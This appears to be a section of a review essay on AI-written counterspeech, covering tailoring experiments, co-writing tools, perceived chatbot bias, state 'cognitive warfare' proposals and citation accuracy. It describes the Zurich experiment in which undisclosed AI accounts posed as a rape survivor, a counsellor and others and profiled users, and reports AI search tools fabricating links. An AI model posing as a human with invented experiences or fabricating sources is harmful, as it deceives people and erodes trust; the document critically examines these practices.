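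Tailoring counterspeech to a specific post can backfire. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which an LLM wrote replies to specific hateful posts. These replies could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. Perhaps the tailored replies gave people the attention or argument they wanted, while the warnings reminded them that their posts could have consequences.

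Cima and colleagues tested which kinds of tailoring help. They used LLaMA2-13B, an old and fairly small open model, to answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They varied what the model received, such as earlier messages in the thread, ten of the commenter's past comments or a summary of the commenter's interests and style. They also trained some versions on Reddit conversations or on examples of counterspeech. The 36 combinations produced 4,608 replies.

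The researchers used automatic measures to narrow these to seven combinations, including the untailored model, which crowdworkers then rated. Replies tailored to both the conversation and the user's history seemed more suitable and persuasive, but several other kinds of tailoring made replies worse. An earlier version of the research, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima and Cresci, 2024), gave a more favorable account, reporting that tailored replies could significantly outperform generic ones without losing other qualities.

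The results don't show that a tailored reply would make anyone more civil, because the people who wrote the toxic comments never saw the replies. Crowdworkers instead judged how likely each reply was to persuade the commenter. The researchers also chose the 20 most typical replies from each combination for rating. These represent ordinary replies fairly well but leave out the rare terrible one, which could do the most damage on a real forum.

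Another remedy is to keep a person in charge of the reply. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people draft counterspeech. The assistant may question a factual claim in a hateful post, but it is instructed not to introduce new facts or statistics. This should prevent many invented figures, but it also rules out the kind of evidence that makes debunking work, so the rule suits replies to hate speech better than replies to conspiracy theories.

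Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, also favour collaboration, arguing that AI can supply facts and emotional support while a human author keeps the reply authentic. The support matters because people who are often targets of hate are also among the most likely to answer it, and answering can be exhausting. However, the tool's developers warn that AI help could make people sound more alike. A person also contributes less if they approve hundreds of drafts a day with hardly a glance.

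### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Cima and colleagues analysed old comments and posted no replies, whereas researchers from the University of Zurich had run AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them.

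Some of the accounts claimed personal experience that the AI could not have had. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the test unrealistic. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The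 university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the results.

A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did, measured by the "deltas" that people on the forum award to comments that change their view. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI replies, and the invented life stories may explain part of the difference.

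The experiment wasn't really counterspeech, since the accounts argued against whatever opinion someone had posted, right or wrong. But a health ministry or a charity could use the same technique against false claims about vaccines. The problem was the fake identities, not the persuasion, which the forum's users had invited. Readers treat a survivor's account as evidence about what abuse is like, so inventing a survivor amounts to fabricating evidence, even if every argument in the comment is sound.

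### Manipulation for a true conclusion

Some people might accept covert persuasion if the conclusion is true and important. If a fake account persuades a parent to have a child vaccinated against measles, the child is safer and the parent no longer holds a false belief. Propagandists already use fear and false identities, so people who correct them without using these methods may be at a disadvantage. El-Sayed and colleagues reject this reasoning because they think manipulation wrongs a person whatever its results.

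One can object to manipulative correction without going that far. If a corrector is mistaken, someone given evidence has a chance to notice, but someone who trusts an invented survivor does not, because inventing a survivor works equally well for a false conclusion. People persuaded this way may also struggle to defend their new belief, which would then be what Mill called a dead dogma.

Manipulation also seems to add little when good evidence is available. Debunking conversations lost most of their effect without evidence and reasoning, and neither fabricated information nor appeals to values clearly made AI more persuasive. Honest correctors therefore seem to lose less persuasive power than the argument for manipulation implies.

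AI counterspeech may be more persuasive if it pretends to be human. Claude's arguments against theories about COVID-19 were about six points less effective when people knew they came from an AI, though that difference may not be real. But people who discovered the deception could start to doubt other corrections, including those from real doctors. The Reddit case suggests that such discoveries also anger many people who weren't deceived.

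Counterspeech can appeal to emotion without being manipulative, because emotion can be an appropriate response to the facts. A description of what measles can do to a child may frighten a parent, but the danger is real. The description becomes manipulative when it exaggerates the risk or keeps the parent from considering the evidence.

One useful test is whether a method would still work if people knew how it worked. Debunking mostly passes, since telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. An invented survivor's story fails because it works only if people believe it. The test is imperfect, since even an honest campaign may lose some influence by disclosing its aims.

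### When people think the corrector is biased

A corrector can also lose influence without having deceived anyone. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who agreed with at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject. One was that each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, after the researchers had randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

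- Participants saw no message about bias.
- A general notice stated that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it.
- A warning stated that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed.
- A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party.

Without a message, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, which is 28 per cent less (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent). After the milder warning the fall was 23 per cent smaller. With the stronger warning, 22.1 per cent of people gave up the claim completely, compared with 34.4 per cent without a message.

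The researchers made the same chatbot look biased in either direction by choosing which true statements about Altman to show people. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign. This resembles paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and a politician could use the same tactic to discredit an accurate chatbot.

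People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. Some of that resistance may have been reasonable, because the warning gave them grounds for checking the chatbot's claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found a left-wing slant in how LLMs discuss American politics, so suspicion of bias is not always mistaken. They also told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' consensus without specifying what it was, which left the model to define the correct view.

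The general notice had no clear effect on correction. That is encouraging for the broad warnings Orchinik and Rand tested, which made people harder to persuade in political conversations. Ideally, a warning would protect people from one-sided persuasion without making them resist accurate corrections. But the two experiments used different wording and topics, so they don't show that any single warning can do both.

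A truthful model still needs a reputation for being even-handed, and claiming to be neutral isn't enough to build one. The model could cite sources that the user's own side trusts, or critics from several parties could test its answers. Neither would stop determined attacks. But distrust only weakened the correction. Even after the stronger warning, the conversation kept about 72 per cent of its effect.

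### Who runs the corrector

Some distrust concerns power more than accuracy. A company with hundreds of millions of users can influence what many of them believe by deciding which claims its chatbot disputes. A government could do the same with its own system, or pressure companies that already have an audience. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention Trump's executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government, which shows a state can try to influence models through what it buys.

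Governments can also influence chatbots they don't control. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked this to state control of the media, whose articles can become training data, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Rieger and Haim warn that networks of AI accounts could flood the web with false stories for future models to learn from.

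Some researchers and officials want democratic states to use AI against foreign influence. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) examines these proposals. NATO governments use the term "cognitive warfare" for campaigns that target whole populations with manipulative messages but stay below the threshold of armed conflict. In December 2024, for example, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported an influence campaign.

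Some of the proposals would only monitor such campaigns, for example through an alert system for NATO agencies. Others would automatically write and distribute factual replies, add warning labels or make false stories less visible. The most intrusive would let an AI-supported system take down messages and ban or punish their authors as a last resort.

Lahmann and colleagues call state intervention of this kind "epistemic paternalism", meaning interference with people, without consulting them, to improve what they know. Platforms also do this, but their users have at least agreed to a contract. A state system would work best if it monitored communication across many platforms. To distinguish hostile accounts from ordinary ones, it would need data on allies and on people with no connection to any campaign. It could mistakenly accuse an innocent person of working for an enemy.

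The benefits are also uncertain. Lahmann and colleagues find that research on how much harm these campaigns cause is inconclusive, and it is often hard to establish who is behind them. They suggest that the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk before the evidence is complete, might justify some measures. These would need a legal basis and would have to be strictly proportionate to the threat.

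Automatic replies are milder than bans because people can still read the original and ignore the answer. At a large enough scale, however, they could have much the same effect as censorship. Rieger and Haim argue that no democratic legal system can legitimately ban opinions as such, although it can ban incitement. But a government that answered every critic with a hundred AI accounts might drive an opinion out of public debate without banning it.

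Disclosure is a partial safeguard. AI labels do little to reduce persuasion, but naming the organisation behind a campaign lets journalists, courts and voters hold that organisation responsible. If a state refused to identify its accounts, it would be asking people to trust corrections from a source they could not question.

Cited sources help readers check a correction without trusting whoever runs the AI, but the sources have to be real and relevant. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools fabricated links. Axios reports that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations of them. According to researchers cited by NPR, about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction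 were fabricated. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story.

Using a range of raters, as Community Notes does, addresses the problem of power more directly, because no single group decides which corrections appear. Rieger and Haim cite Wikipedia as an example of open, participatory rules. Even professional fact-checkers often reach different verdicts on the same post, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to one of them.

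This is much harder in a private chat, which outside raters can't see. A company could instead publish its chatbot's answers to common disputed questions and let people with different politics rate them. Users can also compare several chatbots. But Rieger and Haim note that developers train their models on overlapping text, so two chatbots that agree may have learned the same mistake.
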